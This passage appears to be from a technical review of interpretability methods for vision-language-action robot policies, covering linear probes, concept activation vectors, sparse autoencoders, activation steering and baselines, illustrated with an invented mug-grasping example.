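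The simulator labels covered 224 facts about objects, such as "bowl 1 is on the plate", and 12 about actions, such as "bowl 1 is grasped" or "the arm should move towards the plate". The team assigned each episode entirely to training or testing. It then trained 66 linear probes, one for object facts and one for action facts on each of the 33 sets of activations.

The researchers expected object facts to be decodable in earlier layers than action facts, since a model has to combine the image with the instruction before it can plan an action. They found no sign of this: accuracy was above 0.90 at most layers for both kinds of fact, and clearly lower only before the first layer. They attribute this to how little the tasks vary. In all ten tasks, the robot picks up a black bowl to place on the plate, and every object except the two bowls starts in the same place. This may have hidden a real difference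 between the layers, so the experiment neither confirms nor rules out their hypothesis.

The low score before the first layer is also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't say which token position the activations come from. The positions haven't exchanged any information at that stage, so if the team used a word's position, the vector contained nothing from the camera and a low score was inevitable.

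Another problem with the label "grasped" is that elapsed time may be a strong confound. In the paper's example episode, the label is still 1 in the final frame, when the bowl is already on the plate. If this is typical, the label changes only once in a successful episode, from 0 to 1. If the robot always grasped the bowl between 40% and 50% of the way through, a rule that switched to "grasped" at 45% would then be right in at least 95% of the frames.

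The team used only successful episodes, so a probe that detected only whether the gripper had closed could have scored just as well. The classes were also unbalanced, which makes an accuracy above 0.90 less impressive. The result is good evidence that OpenVLA's activations distinguish the time before a grasp from the time after it, at least in familiar scenes, but it is not good evidence that they distinguish a secure hold from a loose one.

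### Predicting what happens next

Probes can also be trained to predict future changes. Molinari and colleagues represented the scene by an averaged vector at OpenVLA's input and trained probes to predict how that vector would change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. On the four LIBERO task sets, the best probes reached an R² of 0.09 to 0.18 for one step and 0.52 to 0.67 for thirty. Probes trained on the policy's activations did better than probes trained on the input vectors alone, and the middle layers generally gave the best results. The researchers conclude that OpenVLA contains a world model, meaning an internal representation of how actions change the scene.

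The evidence does not establish that conclusion. Each recorded moment has only one future, so a probe could predict the change from the movement the policy is about to make, or from how the task usually continues. The probe could do either even if the policy does not represent what its actions cause.

Jeong and colleagues designed a better test for this. They used OpenVLA-OFT on a task in which the robot puts two mugs on two plates, and tried 32 sequences of eight actions from each of 404 simulated states. On held-out episodes, a probe that combined the activation with the action sequence predicted the mugs' movement with an R² of 0.90 to 0.98. A simpler version, which assumed that a given sequence has the same effect in every state, reached 0.80 to 0.95. The activations therefore help to predict what an action would do in a particular state. An ordinary linear probe predicted the mugs' current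 height with an R² of about 0.96. This is encouraging for definitions of a grasp that depend on the mug rising with the hand.

### States, actions and steering in four models

Buurmeijer and colleagues compared the broadest range of models. They probed π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 on simulated data from LIBERO and real-robot data from DROID, and OpenVLA on BridgeData V2, another real-robot dataset. They trained the probes to predict the robot's current state (hand position, hand orientation and gripper opening) and the corresponding parts of its next action.

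Linear probes decoded states better than actions in every case. R² ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 for the hand's position and from 0.53 to 0.99 for its orientation, well above the scores for actions. Probes classified the gripper's state almost perfectly, but their accuracy for the gripper command varied more. The scores for actions fell by about a third from LIBERO to DROID, whereas those for states hardly changed. The researchers suggest that policies trained on scripted simulated demonstrations learn a more rigid link between state and action. They add that real action data are noisier, which would lower R² even if the policy encoded its actions equally well.

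When a model receives joint readings as input, a high probe score for states may show only that the network has preserved those readings. OpenVLA gets no joint readings, so its scores are better evidence of what a policy extracts from a camera. The reported scores could be somewhat too high because the researchers chose the best layer using the same held-out 10% of the data on which they report its score. Splitting episodes between the training and held-out data could also raise the scores, and the researchers don't say whether they kept episodes whole.

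Buurmeijer and colleagues wrote in the abstract of the conference version that actions were poorly separable in OpenVLA but accurately recoverable in π0.5, and they attributed the difference to the models' design. In the current version, they report a larger gap between simulated and real data than between designs. They tested OpenVLA only on BridgeData V2 and tested no other model on that dataset, so the comparison can't separate the effect of OpenVLA's design from that of the data.

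The team then used its probes to steer π0.5. The method makes the smallest change to the activations that brings the probe's prediction into a chosen range. If the prediction is already in range, it changes nothing. Otherwise it adds

u = (target − prediction) × w / ‖w‖²

to the vector at every position. For example, with w = (3, 4), a prediction of 15 and an upper limit of 10, u is −5 × (3, 4)/25 = (−0.6, −0.8). Adding u changes the prediction by 3 × (−0.6) + 4 × (−0.8) = −5, exactly as required. This guarantees what the probe predicts, but the robot's behaviour has to be tested separately.

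The table shows how often the robot made the preferred choice. "Value vectors" is an earlier steering method. The wine-bottle figures come from 100 simulated starting conditions, and the others from 50 runs per method on a real robot.

| Preferred choice | Unmodified π0.5 | Changed prompt | Value vectors | Steering with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by the base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
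| Grasp a coffee mug by the handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana for the blender, not a metal fork | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl for the oven, not a plastic one | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

In another simulated experiment, the team steered the robot to lift an object either at most 10 cm or at least 20 cm. Steering greatly increased how often the robot kept to the limit, and most tasks still succeeded. It added about 1% to the computing time. Simply clipping the commanded movement also worked well, so steering seems more useful for choices that are hard to express as a limit on motion, such as where to grasp.

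The mug result is striking because the probe's training data, 50 runs of the unmodified policy, included only seven handle grasps (14%). The steering results also show that changing activations along the probe's direction changes what the robot does, which the decoding scores can't show. But the probe distinguished handle grasps from rim grasps, and every method grasped the mug successfully, so the experiment couldn't test whether π0.5 represents the difference between a secure hold and one that is about to fail.

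## Concept vectors and sparse features

A high probe score doesn't show that the policy uses the concept. A concept activation vector helps test whether it does. The vector is a direction in the activations, found with the same labels as a probe, and a tester uses it to calculate how the policy's output would respond to slightly more of the concept. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into thousands of features without labels. The tester needs labels only afterwards, to name the features, so the method is useful when few frames have trustworthy labels.

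### Concept activation vectors

Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2017 for image classifiers. In a standard example, a tester wants to know whether a network that recognizes zebras relies on stripes. The tester records one layer's activations for images with and without stripes, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the boundary between the groups and points towards the images with stripes. For a linear probe, v is the weight vector w, usually rescaled to length 1.

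Let h be the activation for an input x, and let g(h) be the output that the rest of the network computes from it. The sensitivity of the output to the concept is

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [g(h + εv) − g(h)] / ε = ∇g(h) · v.

The gradient ∇g(h) gives the rate at which the output changes with each number in h. If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and v is (0.6, 0.8), their dot product S is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so moving h slightly towards the concept raises the output. The usual score is the share of test inputs for which S is positive.

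Because the score depends only on the sign of S, a score of 1 can come from negligible effects. A meaningless direction also doesn't reliably score 0.5. If the gradient points in much the same direction on every frame, almost any v will score close to 0 or 1. The tester therefore needs to compare the score with the scores of vectors fitted to random groups of examples.

An image classifier has an obvious output to examine, such as its score for "zebra", but a robot policy outputs several continuous numbers. Sagar, Taparia and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to such outputs in *Trustworthy Conceptual Explanations for Neural Networks in Robot Decision-Making* and called the result BaTCAVe. The tester first defines an "action concept", a condition on the output such as "the hand moves down and to the right while the gripper is open", and calculates sensitivities only for actions that meet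 it.

BaTCAVe also attaches an uncertainty to the score. A limited set of examples often leaves room for many different boundaries, so the method fits a probability distribution over v instead of a single vector. It draws R vectors from this distribution and computes

mean score = (1 / RN) × Σ 1[∇g(hₙ) · vᵣ > 0],

where the sum runs over all N test inputs and all R vectors, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The standard deviation of the score shows how much it depends on the exact boundary. Sagar and colleagues recommend trusting a score only if the classifier also separates held-out examples accurately.

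In the first BaTCAVe experiment, the researchers trained an image network to steer a small wheeled robot around an orange box, using 175 images with the obstacle and 175 without. They described the training to 20 engineering students, many of whom guessed that the network had learned to detect orange. BaTCAVe gave darkness a higher score than orange, and the network's confidence did change when the researchers varied the brightness of the box. When they retrained only the last layer, orange gained importance relative to darkness.

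They then tested a simulated arm whose policy received numerical readings instead of images. For upward movement in a cube-lifting task, the object's readings scored 0.98 ± 0.10 and the gripper's opening 0.39 ± 0.48. A standard deviation of 0.48 is almost the largest possible for a score with a mean of 0.39, so the score must have jumped between nearly 0 and nearly 1 depending on the vector drawn. It therefore gives almost no information about the gripper. The concepts were also simpler than a secure hold, because the positive examples had real readings from one sensor and random numbers elsewhere, while the negative examples were entirely random.

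Two further experiments used cameras. When a policy for the same cube task received images and a language command, the verb mattered most at the moment of lifting, but the scores for image concepts were very uncertain. In a driving simulator, the score was 0 at the end of the image-processing layers and 0.82 in a later layer, and the team concluded that the driving errors did not originate in the image layers. However, a score of 0 means only that S was never positive, so a concept that consistently turned the wheel the other way would also score 0.

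None of these policies was a VLA model. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) have since made what amounts to the same calculation on π0.5. They compared the gradient of the action with directions that predict a decision, such as moving along the positive x-axis. Every direction they tested, including those of four supervised probes, had a negative cosine with the gradient, from −0.08 to −0.26. A small step along the direction for "moving along +x" would therefore make the policy move less along +x, even though probes decoded such decisions almost perfectly.

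### How a sparse autoencoder works

A layer probably represents more quantities than it has numbers, so each number mixes parts of several quantities. Researchers call this superposition. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few learned features, each with its own fixed direction. In the version that Ahmed and colleagues use, the encoder computes

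f(h) = ReLU(W h + b),

where W and b are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result has one number per feature, and most of them are zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as

ĥ = c + Σ αᵢuᵢ,

where c is a learned constant vector, uᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and αᵢ is the feature's strength, equal to fᵢ times a learned scale. Training minimizes

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ αᵢ.

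The first part penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features or strong ones. For example, take an activation of (3, 4), three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and c = 0. The autoencoder can rebuild the activation exactly with 3 units of the first feature and 4 of the second, which adds 7λ to the loss, or with 5 units of the third, which adds only 5λ. Training therefore favours a separate feature for a pattern that recurs in many frames, which might correspond to something a person can name, such as a closed gripper.

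A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a policy's activations accurately and still lose information the policy needs. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced a layer's activations with their reconstructions while the policy ran. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variance, but success fell from 68% to zero. OpenVLA chooses each movement from a set of discrete bins, so small errors can change which bin it picks, and they add up over an episode. π0.5, which outputs continuous movements, still succeeded in at least 95% of trials at every layer they tested. A tester should run the policy on reconstructed activations before drawing conclusions from the features.

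The features have no names at first, so a person usually looks at the frames where a feature is strongest and describes what those frames have in common. Captions of the frames could also be used to name features, but the VLA studies have mostly used other labels. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* compares tasks that involve a concept with tasks that don't. Jin and colleagues had a vision-language model write short descriptions of events, but they didn't use the text to select features. Ahmed and colleagues took their labels from the simulator or, on a real robot, from automatic tracking.

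### Naming a feature by rule

Ahmed and colleagues call their method MIND. They fix the list of possible concepts before looking at any activations. Some describe states, such as "the bowl is grasped", and others describe decisions, such as "the gripper closes next". A feature "fires" when its strength exceeds a fraction τ of its maximum, and the method tries τ = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. For each pair of a concept and a τ, it calculates two numbers:

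precision = the share of the feature's firings at which the concept is true

recall = the share of the concept's cases at which the feature fires.

A pair qualifies if its precision is at least 0.9, its recall is at least 0.05 and the feature fires at least 50 times. The qualifying pair with the highest recall gives the feature its name.

In an invented example, the tester uses 10,000 frames from the mug recording. The gripper is closed in 5,000 of them, and in 4,000 of those the mug is held securely. One feature gives these results:

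| Concept | τ | Firings | Concept true | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held securely | 0 | 1,000 | 850 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Held securely | 0.2 | 600 | 570 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Gripper closed | 0 | 1,000 | 990 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Gripper closed | 0.2 | 600 | 600 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

The first row fails the precision floor. Of the other three, "gripper closed" at τ = 0 has the highest recall, so it becomes the feature's name. Without "gripper closed" on the list, the feature would have been named "held securely". The list therefore has to include the confounds as well as the concept of interest.

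The method then tests the name on held-out episodes, with the concept and τ unchanged. The feature must meet the same floors and fire in at least five episodes, with no more than half of its firings in any one episode. Suppose the tester did leave out "gripper closed", but in some held-out episodes a person takes the mug away, leaving the gripper empty. The feature fires 200 times, and the hold is secure in 150 of those cases. Its precision of 0.75 is below the floor, so it loses the name. Without those episodes, it might have kept the wrong name.

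The second test also removes features that match by luck. Suppose a tester has 100 labelled frames, each equally likely to be positive or negative, and a meaningless feature fires on ten of them. The chance that all ten are positive is 1 in 1,024. MIND's autoencoder for OpenVLA has 16,384 features, so if all of them were like this, about 16 would get a precision of 1 by luck. The chance that any of those 16 would get a precision of 1 again on a second set of 100 frames is under 2%.

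Noisy captions could also cause a tester to reject an accurate feature. In the invented audit, the captions marked only 51 of the 61 secure holds as secure, so a feature that fired only on secure holds would have a measured precision of about 0.84, below the floor of 0.9. A tester who names features from captions like these should lower the floor or check the firings with push tests.

### MIND on three policies

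Ahmed and colleagues tested MIND on OpenVLA, π0.5 and LingBot-VLA, which also has an action expert. They ran OpenVLA on three of the LIBERO task sets, each with ten tasks and twenty starting arrangements. They used nine tasks and twelve arrangements to train the autoencoder and choose the names, alternating frames between the two steps. They then tested the names on the other eight arrangements and on the tenth task. Alternate frames are too similar for the training and naming data to count as independent, but the test data came from separate episodes.

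LingBot-VLA ran two simulated tasks, lifting a pot and pressing a bell. π0.5 ran four LIBERO tasks, with objects displaced and rotated until 30% of attempts failed. A version of π0.5 also ran two tasks on a real arm. In the first, it put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot. In the second, it stacked cups.

For comparison, the team applied the same naming rule to individual coordinates of the activation vector, to random directions and to shuffled labels. On OpenVLA, they also tried individual neurons and the features of an untrained copy of the model. None of these baselines produced a name that remained valid on OpenVLA's held-out episodes, whereas 28 to 59 of MIND's features per task set kept their names at new starting arrangements. On the simulated π0.5 tasks, the features covered 42 to 53 concepts per task, compared with 13 to 16 for individual coordinates.

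On the real robot, MIND's features at the last position of the instruction covered 14 concepts in the stove task and 6 in the cup task, while the baselines covered none. But linear probes on the same layer decoded all the concepts the team tested, with a median AUROC above 0.99 in both tasks. The lack of a named feature is therefore poor evidence that a policy doesn't represent a concept.

To test whether the policy uses a feature, the team held it at 1.5 times its maximum strength while the simulated robot ran. On OpenVLA, this worked for twelve of fourteen motion concepts. For those twelve, the share of steps in which the arm made the named movement rose from between 0 and 0.25 to between 0.92 and 1.00. Other features and random directions barely changed it. For the other two concepts, both downward movements, the share rose from about 0.35 to 0.68 and 0.54. Directions fitted to the labels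 by regression worked about as well as single features on the twelve and better on the other two. All fourteen concepts were movements, so the experiment didn't test whether OpenVLA uses a feature for a state such as "grasped".

On π0.5, the feature for moving along +x had the opposite effect, as expected from the gradients. Holding it high lowered the share of steps along +x from 0.36 to 0.06, compared with 0.48 for random features. A feature loosely associated with −x raised the share to 1.00, but the robot then failed every trial.

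Ahmed and colleagues attribute the reversal to how π0.5 encodes its decisions. A more specific explanation might be that the action expert refines a partly finished movement and the feature tracks how much +x movement is already in it. Holding the feature high would then cause a correction in the opposite direction, as overwriting the wrist angle did in MolmoBot. Ahmed and colleagues report no test of this explanation.

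### Detecting a failure and naming its type

MIND also uses the named features to monitor the robot. For each feature, the monitor records whether it is on, how often it has been on over three recent periods and how often it has switched. A small model converts these numbers into a failure score. The table compares the monitor's AUROC with that of a similar monitor that uses the full activation. The figures in brackets are the share of successful attempts that caused a false alarm.

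| Policy and task | Named features | Full activation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 1.00 (3%) | 1.00 (2%) |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | 0.89 (5%) | 0.91 (7%) |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 0.92 (5%) | 0.92 (7%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 (4%) | 0.60 (4%) |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.72 (2%) | 0.63 (3%) |
| π0.5, simulation | 0.991 (3%) | 0.988 (6%) |
| π0.5, real robot, stove | 0.70 (13%) | 0.74 (13%) |
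| π0.5, real robot, cups | 0.60 (0%) | 0.61 (13%) |

In simulation, restricting the monitor to named features reduced its accuracy little or not at all. In the π0.5 simulation, the restricted monitor detected 99% of failures, compared with 95% for the monitor that used the full activation, and its median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began instead of 25.

The results on the real robot are much less certain. The robot made only 19 stove attempts and 22 cup attempts, with eight successes in each task, and the 95% intervals for both monitors include chance. The operator usually stopped a failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, which left little of the failure to detect. The best of several variants reached 0.84 on the stove and 0.70 on the cups. The team had fixed the variants in advance, but choosing the best by its results probably inflates these scores.

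Attempts to identify the type of failure were mostly wrong. A language model received a record of which named features had been active and wrote a short diagnosis. The diagnosis matched the simulator's failure category for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, and a simple rule applied to the same record matched it for 16. On the simulated π0.5 tasks, the language model was right for a third of the detected failures.

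The language model mostly read the record correctly, and 85% to 89% of its answers about OpenVLA's grasping, holding, placing and motion agreed with the record. But the record lacked the information needed to distinguish one type of failure from another. On the real stove task, the diagnosis was right for 3 of the 8 failures the team could score. The main confusion came from features for holding the lid, which fired briefly in attempts where the robot never grasped it. A feature for "the mug is held" with the same fault would be useless as a safety check.

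### Whether the features are general or memorized

A feature is useful for a concept check only if it means the same thing in new scenes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on activations from π0.5 and OpenVLA, averaged over all tokens of a frame. They could interpret 95 of 120 randomly sampled features, but most features seemed tied to particular scenes or episodes.

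To classify the rest automatically, they labelled 30 features by hand for each dataset, half as general and half as memorized, and fitted a logistic model to four measures. For LIBERO, the model is

P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r),

where o is the average number of times the feature switches on in an episode where it is active, c is the share of episodes in which it is active, a is its typical peak strength, and r is the average length of an active stretch as a share of the episode. It classified 97.4% of the features in π0.5's backbone as memorized after training on LIBERO. A separate model for the more varied DROID data put the figure at 89.2%. For OpenVLA, the figure was 99.6%. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) has since used the same four measures, along with three others, to compare VLA models with policies that also predict future images.

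The formula makes it hard for a feature that switches on once per episode to count as general. Even if the feature is active in every episode (o = 1 and c = 1), the first three terms add up to −0.51, which gives a probability of about 0.38. The probability could exceed 0.5 only if the feature's peak strength were unusually high. In the mug task, a feature for "held securely" would normally switch on once per successful attempt, so the model would probably classify it as memorized. Swann and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. One feature that responded to the arm's starting position appeared in 73% of LIBERO episodes and still counted as memorized.

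The few general features affected the robot in ways that fit the situations in which they were active. One, for example, was active when the gripper was lined up above an object. When the team strengthened it in three tasks, the robot hovered over the object instead of picking it up.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that the pessimistic conclusion depends on averaging the tokens and having a person name the features. They trained on each token separately and found names that remained accurate on new episodes. But none of their ablations (experiments that remove or replace one part of the method) tested averaged tokens or hand-written names, so they haven't isolated the cause.

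The two sets of results are also closer than they seem. In each task set, at most 59 of MIND's 16,384 OpenVLA features (about 0.4%) kept their names in the main test. Swann and colleagues classified about 0.4% of their OpenVLA features as general. These percentages measure different things, since a feature can be general without matching a concept on MIND's list, but both results are compatible with a few general features among thousands of narrow ones.

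Swann and colleagues also tried keeping tokens separate, and the features became harder to interpret. They found fewer than ten general features per layer, and many of those responded most strongly to words such as "the" and "and". This is only weak evidence against averaging as the cause of the problem, because they still averaged all the patches of each camera image into one vector.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* shows that averaging can destroy information the policy needs. Averaging π0.5's 50 action tokens and putting the reconstruction back into the policy reduced success from 89.9% to 3.3%, although the reconstruction captured over 95% of the variance. This is unsurprising, because the 50 tokens describe different moments of the coming movement. SmolVLA did about equally well with and without averaging, and an earlier version of the study reported that X-VLA did better with averaging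 (81% success) than without it (51%). Features can still be recognizable when the reconstruction is a poor replacement for the activations, so these experiments don't settle whether averaging makes features look memorized.

The same study presents other evidence that policies memorize positions. It recorded activations during one task and inserted them into the action expert during another. π0.5 then followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of episodes, which the study interprets as a stored movement tied to fixed coordinates. But the inserted activations replaced those at every action position in layers 16 and 17, the last two layers of π0.5's action expert. Activations there already contain the nearly finished movement, so the policy would replay it whether or not it had a general concept of the task.

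### Features tied to events

Jin and colleagues select features without concept labels. They simplify the path of the robot's hand into a few straight segments and treat the points where the segments meet as candidate events. They group similar events using the images, the robot's state and the time in the episode, then look for features that spike or change level at those moments.

Switching off the five highest-ranked features in OpenVLA, one at a time, lowered success by an average of 19.2 percentage points, from 68.0% to 48.8%. Features chosen for high average activity near the events lowered it by 4.2 points, and random features had almost no effect. Timing therefore helped identify features that affected success. But the top five weren't specific to one event or task, since switching them off lowered success about as much in other tasks from the same set.

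The results on π0.5 depended on which part of the model was edited. In the backbone, no group of single features lowered average success by more than 2.8 points. In the action expert, success fell to between 0% and 15% with every ranking except random selection.

The small effect in the backbone doesn't prove that its features are irrelevant, because a network can store the same information in several places. When SmolVLA lost an entire layer of its action expert in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, its average success on LIBERO-Goal fell only from 74.8% to 71.0%. A collapse in success is also hard to interpret, because a robot that fails at everything gives no evidence about a particular concept.

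### Choosing a method when labels are scarce

For a single concept such as a secure hold, a linear probe is the best place to start. A concept activation vector is nearly always worth adding because it needs no further labels and takes only one gradient calculation per frame. With few labels, BaTCAVe's uncertainty estimate is especially useful because it shows whether the examples determine a direction. But low uncertainty doesn't rule out a confound that all the examples share.

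A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels, but it needs a lot of data and computing time. MIND used three to four million activation vectors for each OpenVLA task set. The mug recording contains about five million vectors at the image positions of one layer (42 gigabytes), but they come from only 200 attempts at a single task. Training an autoencoder for one concept is therefore rarely worthwhile. It makes more sense when the tester has many concepts to check, doesn't know which concepts matter, or can download features someone else has trained on the same policy.

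When features already exist, a tester can concentrate the reference labels on the most informative frames. If captions suggest five features that might represent a secure hold, running the push test on 50 firings of each, all from different attempts, takes 5 × 50 × 6 = 1,500 short simulations at six per test. Labelling every tenth frame would take 12,000. The tests measure each feature's precision directly. The tester can then estimate recall from that precision, the number of firings and the share of secure holds in a random audit. Confirming the feature that looks best still requires separate episodes.

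The event method needs no concept labels, but testing its candidates requires many runs of the policy. It also detects only events that change the hand's path. As Jin and colleagues point out, an object can slip without affecting that path, so the method could miss the failures that matter most for a secure hold.

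## Ruling out other explanations for a high score

Suppose the linear probe for "the mug is held securely" gets an AUROC of 0.95 on held-out attempts. (This figure and the others for the mug are invented.) A rule that uses only the gripper's opening gets 0.93, because a mug stops the fingers partway and a medium opening usually means a mug is between them. The probe may therefore be measuring little more than the gripper's opening.

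### Simpler explanations to compare

A tester can only notice that a high score has another cause by scoring simpler explanations on the same frames. The table lists comparisons for the probe with an AUROC of 0.95.

| Comparison | AUROC | What a clearly higher probe score excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same answer | 0.50 | The probe only reflects how common secure holds are |
| Elapsed time | 0.86 | The probe only tracks the usual schedule of an attempt |
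| Gripper opening | 0.93 | The probe only measures how far the fingers have closed |
| All joint readings, including the opening | 0.94 | The probe only recognizes the robot's pose |
| Features from a general image network | 0.91 | Ordinary vision features would do as well |
| An untrained copy of the policy | 0.85 | The network's structure alone makes the label decodable |
| Labels swapped between attempts | 0.86 | Typical timing or overfitting produces the score |

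The score for elapsed time follows from the earlier example, in which the secure hold lasts from just after frame 40 to the end of each of the 150 successful attempts. Every secure frame is therefore late. Of the 11,000 frames without a secure hold, 8,000 are early and rank below the secure frames, and 3,000 are late and tie with them. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (8,000 + 1,500)/11,000, or about 0.86.

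A baseline has to be flexible enough to use its input well. A logistic regression on the gripper's opening can learn only that smaller openings mean a more secure hold, or the reverse, so it might rate a gripper that has closed on air as the most secure. A small decision tree can learn that medium openings are the secure ones.

Baselines like these can beat a probe on real policies. In *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy Can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) trained probes on four VLA models to predict how far a simulated robot had opened a drawer. On new starting arrangements, the probes' average errors ranged from 3.7 to 7.3 mm. A baseline that used only the time and the robot's configuration, with no image, had an average error of 1.5 mm. For a faucet's angle, the baseline's error was 2.8 degrees and the probes' errors ranged from 2.7 to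 4.0 degrees.

The comparison with a general image network concerns a different claim. If its features do as well as the policy's activations, the concept is still decodable from the policy, but the score is no evidence that robot training had anything to do with it. In the same study, a probe on DINOv3, a network trained only on images, predicted the drawer's position with an error of 3.9 mm, about as well as the best VLA models. (The researchers tested it on only three images per run, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.)

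An untrained copy has the same layers as the policy but random weights. Random layers scramble their input without erasing it, so a probe can often still decode a lot from their output. In the MIND experiments, no feature of an untrained OpenVLA kept its name on new episodes. An untrained copy is a more demanding baseline for a probe than for a single feature, because a probe can combine thousands of numbers.

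Shuffled labels show how well the same procedure scores when the labels are unrelated to what happened in an attempt. Shuffling individual frames also destroys the timing, which makes the comparison too easy to beat. It is better to give each attempt the complete label sequence of another attempt. The control probe can still learn from these labels that holds occur late, which is why it scores 0.86 in the table rather than 0.50.

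### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with thousands of weights can also score well by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied probes that predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language network. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. They defined

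selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The nonlinear probe's extra 0.1 points on the real task are poor evidence of a nonlinear code, because that probe could also memorize most of the control task's random labels.

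Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe reached 96.3% accuracy on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, but its selectivity there was only 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the untrained network and on the first layer rely more on recognizing the word than probes on the second layer do.

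For the mug recording, a control task needs random labels tied to something that appears in both training and test attempts. If the recording contains 20 mugs with ten attempts each, the tester can toss a coin for each mug and give all its frames the resulting label. A probe that predicts these labels well on new attempts with the same mugs has memorized the mugs. Tossing a coin for each attempt would not work, because every probe would score about 50% when whole attempts are held out.

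Control labels can also help test whether a probe's AUROC comes from timing. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's reasoning would work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position. One control gave all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, and the real probes beat this second control by an average AUROC of 0.28 on one model and 0.26 on another.

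*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes Hewitt and Liang's control task because the best model for it is a pure memorizer, so the task doesn't resemble the real one. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe's accuracy on a control task was only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other experiments suggested otherwise. A high control score can mean that the activations identify the word clearly, even if the probe is weak. The same could happen with mugs, because a VLA model's activations probably identify them well.

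Selectivity doesn't address confounds, which is a more serious limitation for robots. A probe that detects only whether the gripper has closed could be highly selective, scoring 0.93 on the real labels for the mugs and near 0.50 on random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the labelled property. That inference would be wrong in the mug example, because the representation might encode only whether the gripper has closed.

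### Counting bits instead of correct answers

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its score. In their setting, Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels, and she has to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a first block without any help. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain after each block. The total, called the online code length, is

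L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and K the number of possible labels. The sum runs over all later labels, and p is the probability that the most recently trained probe gives to the correct label. A confident, correct prediction costs almost nothing, while a probability of 0.5 costs one bit.

Suppose Alice sends 160 yes-or-no labels, one per attempt, in blocks of 20, 20, 40 and 80. The first block takes 20 bits. If the probe then gives the correct labels probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in successive blocks, the total is about 55 bits. For a harder pattern, the probabilities might be 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, for a total of about 82 bits. The second probe ends up as good as the first but needs more data, as one would expect if it were memorizing many special cases.

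Voita and Titov found that a probe on ELMo's lowest layer was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but the code length was 302 kilobits for the random labels and 173 for the real ones. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of ten probe designs, while code length ranked them correctly in all ten. Code length also separated trained networks from untrained ones more clearly. In one comparison, accuracy was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the untrained one, while the code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

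A confound such as the gripper's opening can still produce a short code, because a rule based on it is easy to learn. A tester could measure what the activations add by calculating the code length from the opening alone, then from the opening and activations together, and counting the bits saved. Neighbouring frames would distort the result if they were split between blocks, so each block should consist of complete attempts.

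### Matched frames for the mug probe

The mug probe scores only 0.02 higher than the baseline, which uses the gripper's opening, but this difference is hard to interpret because most comparisons in the full recording are easy. Both methods get nearly all of the easy ones right, such as a secure hold against an open gripper early in the approach. The hard comparisons are between secure and insecure holds with similar gripper openings.

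A matched test set contains only pairs of frames with the same gripper opening and the same time since the fingers closed. In each pair, one frame shows an insecure hold and the other shows a secure hold from a different attempt. Push tests determine which holds are secure. Any rule that uses only the opening and the time gives both frames in a pair the same score, so its scores have the same distribution for secure and insecure holds, and its AUROC is 0.50.

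| Test frames | Probe | Gripper opening alone |
|---|---|---|
| All frames | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Matched for opening and time since closing | 0.68 | 0.50 |

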